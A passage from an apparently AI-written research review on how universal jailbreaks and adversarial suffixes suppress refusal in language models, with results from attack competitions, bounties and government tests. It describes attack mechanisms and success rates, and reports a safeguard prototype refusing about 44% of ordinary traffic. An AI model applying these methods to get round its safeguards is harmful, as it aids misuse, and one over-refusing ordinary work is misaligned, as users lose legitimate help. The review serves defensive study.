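Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although those for safety refusals resembled one another. Changing the activations along any of them had much the same effect on behavior. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and others, which found families of directions that can control refusal. A suffix may therefore have several ways to suppress refusal.

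A model may also represent a prompt as harmful and still not refuse. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal separate in certain layers, most clearly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It proposes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal remains. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that the refusal direction itself stayed active in the middle layers during jailbreaks, so some attacks may keep the refusal signal from reaching the output instead of stopping it from forming.

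Other evidence suggests that suffixes act earlier. According to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a few tokens in a suffix account for much of its effect, and they affect refusal in a similar way to suppressing the model's features for harm. The studies used different attacks and measured different features, so both findings could be correct for the cases examined.

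### Suffixes as ordinary features

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, propose that adversarial suffixes carry features the model uses in ordinary text. They tested whether a suffix could break a model's safety training without any harmful examples in the search. They took 1,000 harmless requests, rewrote the answers in a fixed format, either as poems or as structured points, and filtered out anything harmful. They then searched for a suffix that made the model answer in that format, and tried it on 500 harmless requests and 520 harmful ones from AdvBench:

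| Format | Model | Harmless requests answered in the format | Success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured points | Llama-2-7B | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Structured points | Mistral-7B | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem | Llama-2-7B | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Poem | Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 66.8% |

Llama-2 almost never answers such requests without an attack, but the suffix for structured points did almost as well on it as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes, which succeeded on 76.7% of the same requests. A search unrelated to harm can therefore produce a universal suffix.

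But the poem suffix was just as good at producing its format on Llama-2 and didn't get the model to comply with any harmful request, so a strong feature is evidently not enough to make a suffix jailbreak the model.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how much each suffix influences the model's final activation. Using suffixes made of vectors instead of words, they correlated the activation for the full prompt with the activations for the suffix alone and the request alone. With the structured-points suffix, the correlation was 0.78 for the suffix and 0.47 for the request. With the poem suffix, it was 0.54 for the suffix and 0.95 for the request. This roughly means that the first suffix hijacks the model and the second doesn't, although the poem figures come from prompts the model refused and may partly reflect the refusal.

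In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues optimized suffixes on 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, then appended them to harmless requests to see whether the suffixes had a recognizable style. One suffix made the model answer in the style of a program in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made it repeat itself. These styles appeared in 54% to 63% of answers to harmless requests, and the suffixes succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests. The researchers picked these suffixes from many by looking for a visible style, and they acknowledge that not all had one, so the experiment doesn't show how common such suffixes are.

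They also removed the safety training of several models, including a GPT model, by fine-tuning them on harmless data in a uniform style. This fits their account, but it is weaker evidence about suffixes because other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals anyway.

*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes a search that puts more weight on the words in the target opening that set the format of the answer. The resulting suffixes often contained format-related words. They also worked better on new questions, likely because the format words are the part of the opening that different requests share.

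### Three explanations or one process?

The three explanations fit together as steps in one process. The suffix takes over attention at the template tokens, so the heads that normally detect a harmful request receive less information about it. The refusal signal then stays low, and some other feature, such as the start of a numbered list, determines how the reply begins. The reply's tokens can still draw on the request directly, which would explain why the model then answers it.

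An experiment without adversarial suffixes supports the link between format and refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused many of the questions in open form but almost none when they had to choose an answer from A to D. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, its activations were about three times as closely aligned with the refusal direction in open form as in multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice activations were close to those for harmless text. The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of the effect, wherever it appeared in the prompt.

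Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of a word that typically starts a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. An ordinary format can therefore compete with refusal, though disabling these heads restored only a small part of the refusal. The effects were weaker on Qwen3-8B.

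A suffix might suppress refusal without dominating attention, or it might dominate attention with a harmless feature and still fail to jailbreak the model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure hijacking strength, refusal suppression and format on the same suffixes, and check whether each still predicts universality when the other two are equal, which none of these studies did.

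Refusal also can't explain every universal suffix. The target model in *FlipJev* had nothing to refuse, yet universal suffixes changed its answers. Five of the nine suffixes kept the full form of a question about whether a particular answer was accurate. The suffixes were also specific to a type of answer. On two datasets, those made for the "Choice" type changed 37% of Choice answers but only 3% of answers of another type in the same request. Features explain this more easily than refusal does.

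### Do the findings hold for larger models?

The refusal direction has the best evidence in larger models, since Arditi and colleagues found it in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The evidence that suffixes act on it comes from smaller models: one suffix was tested on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and many suffixes on models with 1 to 13 billion. Ben-Tov and colleagues found correlations between hijacking and universality in models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and tested interventions on models with up to 8 billion.

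Suppressing hijacking was least effective on the largest of the three models, but the models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Penalizing refusal on Llama-3-8B also helped GCG suffixes transfer to GPT-4o, which suggests that the two models share some weakness but doesn't show that the suffixes had the same internal effect on both.

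Suffixes may have other ways to prevent refusal in models that reason before answering. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small share of attention heads in such models suppress refusal. A suffix that could act through those heads might not need to dominate the final template tokens, but the study's evidence concerns the models' own reasoning.

In Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments, the prompt was short and the suffix sat directly before the template tokens. When an agent reads an email, pages of other text may follow an injected string, and these studies don't show whether the string could dominate attention from there.

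## Evidence from attack competitions and deployed systems

Most of the suffixes in the earlier experiments came from searches on small open models. Competitions and safeguard tests add hundreds of human attackers, models that were current at the time and, in some cases, the filters that companies use with them. But they aren't controlled experiments. Attackers choose how long to spend on each problem, copy whatever worked before, and aren't assigned to write either a new attack for each prompt or a single attack for all of them. The results therefore can't show which kind of attack succeeds more often for the same effort.

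Most of the successful attacks are also readable templates written by people, with a place to insert the request, so they are poor evidence about whether an unreadable string would succeed. They are still relevant to reuse, because a template with fixed wording, like a universal suffix, can be used for many requests but may not fit any one of them exactly. The closest laboratory equivalent is the pair of reusable wrappers that Hofer and colleagues placed around an attacker's goal.

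### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan AI opened in March 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, some by chatting with the agent and some by planting text for it to read. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every behaviour the contest targeted.

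To find reused attacks, the researchers turned each successful single-message attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They linked two attacks if they targeted different behaviours and had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where identical texts score 1. Each connected group formed a cluster, and they plotted the clusters that covered at least five behaviours and two models. They called the reusable attacks "a significant subset" of the successful ones but did not give a count or share in their discussion. They reported that most attacks were "highly tailored" to one behaviour and one model.

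"Tailored" here describes an attack's wording, so a tailored attack might still have worked in other scenarios. If a contestant used an attack only once, the clustering can't show whether it would have. A long description of the goal could also push two copies of one template below the 0.9 threshold. The prizes, however, encouraged contestants to reuse successful attacks, because they partly rewarded the total number of successes.

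The researchers report success rates for one template in which only the harmful request changed. It worked on 58% of all behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are close to a universality score, but the researchers picked the template as an illustration, so it is probably among the best of thousands.

The researchers also built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten broke nearly all of them on most models. Each attack had already worked on the same behaviour with at least one model, so the result measures transfer between models, not reuse across behaviours. Still, it suggests that someone with a small collection of old attacks would rarely need a new one.

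### The 2026 indirect-injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest on planted text. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

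Contestants saw the whole conversation that came before their text and knew the exact action they had to cause. Like a single-task attacker, they could tailor every attempt and did not have to reuse attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues define a universal cluster as a group of successful attacks, linked by cosine similarity above 0.8, that covers at least three scenarios. They found five:

| Submissions | Scenarios (of 41) | Models (of 13) | Mean similarity | Contributors |
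|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 | 9 |

The 63 submissions in the largest cluster together covered 21 scenarios and 9 models, but they don't show that one string worked on all of them. Each submission is a success on one scenario with one model, so the cluster documents success on at most a third of the 189 possible pairs. The wording also varied slightly between submissions. Because the researchers clustered only successes, nobody knows how often the template failed, so its success rate can't be compared with those of the laboratory suffixes.

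Together the five clusters contain 117 attacks, which is 1.4% of all successes, or 4.4% if the clustering covered only the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept for a benchmark. Either way, the great majority of successful attacks belonged to no universal cluster, even though this contest used a looser similarity threshold than the 2025 one. A few people with a good template still had a visible effect, as successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time contestants discovered the broadly reusable templates.

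When the researchers reran the benchmark attacks on every model, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Korgul and colleagues found the same asymmetry with their injection templates. In both cases, some of the asymmetry follows from how often each model fails.

### Asking for one jailbreak that answers everything

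Anthropic has tested universality more directly, by offering bounties for universal jailbreaks. It guards some of its models with classifiers that block harmful content. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. They estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

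None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports had answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report had answers to more than five.

Of all these tests, this bounty also comes closest to including a per-prompt arm. At the half-detail standard, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. At least one attack therefore worked on each question, though no single attack worked on all of them, a gap that the theoretical inequality allows. Pooling all the testers' reports favors the per-prompt side, and the gap was much smaller for a single attacker. At the full-detail standard, the most successful tester answered six questions by combining all their reports, compared with five for the best single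 report.

Nine reports answered more than six questions. If successes on different questions had been independent, no more than about three reports should have done so, even if every question had been as easy as the easiest one. Attacks that worked on some questions evidently tended to work on others, though part of this pattern may come from skilled testers who worked harder on every question.

The bounty has two large weaknesses as a test of a usable defence. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues also think that many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest.

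In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of an improved system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants eventually did. Anthropic accepted only one of the four as having a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case that needed substantial changes for some questions, and the other two answered all eight without a universal method.

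A follow-up paper from January 2026 gives the most useful comparison of partial and universal success. Sharma and colleagues tested four versions of the defence with eight questions each. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions at half detail, and as universal if it answered all eight:

| Defence | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal among them |
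|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 21 attacks that got past five questions, only five worked on all eight. Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find universal attacks on the earlier classifiers. The universal attack on the second system took 100 hours.

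The absence of universal jailbreaks in tests of the final version is only limited evidence that it is robust. At the rate seen with the earlier classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, and none about a third of the time. Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version, well below the effort in the first bounty. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty did, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of work.

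### Government and independent tests

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute reports a 40-fold increase between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. It also says it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

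How hard it is to jailbreak a model depends about as much on the type of request as on the model. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. A claim that a model has no known universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it specifies the type of request.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This may have been the same test.

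The broadest comparison of companies comes from the research group FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built jailbreak templates from 67 mostly public techniques, combining them at random for 1,000 templates and with expert guidance for another 500. They called a template universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains, four covering weapons and one covering cyberattacks. These are the numbers from July 2026:

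| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random templates | Universal, of 500 expert-guided templates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers estimate that finding a universal jailbreak through random combination cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, so universal jailbreaks for these two models can be found without an elaborate search. However, the standard for universality here is easier to meet than Anthropic's. A template that succeeds on 75% of requests would get answers to all eight questions in a list only about 10% of the time if its failures were independent.

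The zeros apply only to ready-made templates. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack by repeatedly querying the target or by using its internals, such as GCG. A model that withstands all 1,500 templates could therefore still be vulnerable to a universal suffix that nobody has searched for. They also found no universal template for GPT-5.5, although the British experts had found a universal jailbreak for that model. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, or the experts may have succeeded because they could adapt to the model's answers.

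OpenAI's *Path to Astra* has since reported progress on the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 59% doesn't necessarily conflict with the zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI presents these figures as a measure of the model's own refusals, and the deployed product also has classifiers that can block what the model lets through. The evaluations also don't separate jailbreaks that work on one request from those that work on many.

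### Why defenders treat the two kinds differently

The distinction mattered in practice in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to IT Brief UK, Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that its testers had found no universal jailbreak. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company also argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to non-universal jailbreaks. If that is right, banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all releases. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but the results of its bounties and the competitions are consistent with it.

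When Anthropic restored access, it published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale has four factors: the jailbreak's breadth ("also known as universality"), how much the attacker gains, how easily they can turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A broad technique lets an attacker hit many targets and is more likely to work at every step of a long process. In the weapons bounty, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting ten in a row would then be about 0.6%, whereas a truly universal jailbreak would get all ten answers.

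The draft scale lets reviewers raise the rating of a narrow technique if a single output is dangerous enough, such as one that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. An attacker may need only one success in that case, so a per-prompt attack would be enough.

A per-prompt attacker has to search again for every request, and a defender may be able to detect the failed attempts. Contestants in the 2026 competition averaged about 31 attempts per success. Sharma and colleagues point out that a company can watch for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and update the defence, neither of which happened in the public demonstration.

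An attacker with a universal string doesn't need those repeated searches, but once the string is known, a filter can look for it and developers can add it to their training data. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that the company accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people spot on social media and other public forums. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Blocking a string made for a single prompt helps much less, because the next request will use a different string.

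Blocking the exact wording of an attack is only a partial defense, even when the attack is universal. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the well-known versions of public techniques, so they rewrote most of the ones they used. They report that the underlying mechanism still works with new wording. Generators such as SALSA can also produce new suffixes quickly.

Defenders therefore try to block the behaviour as well as the string. After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic (2026) trained a new classifier to catch what the reported technique did. Such a classifier can stop reworded copies of an attack, but it can also stop legitimate work, and the company says the behaviour in question was routine defensive security.
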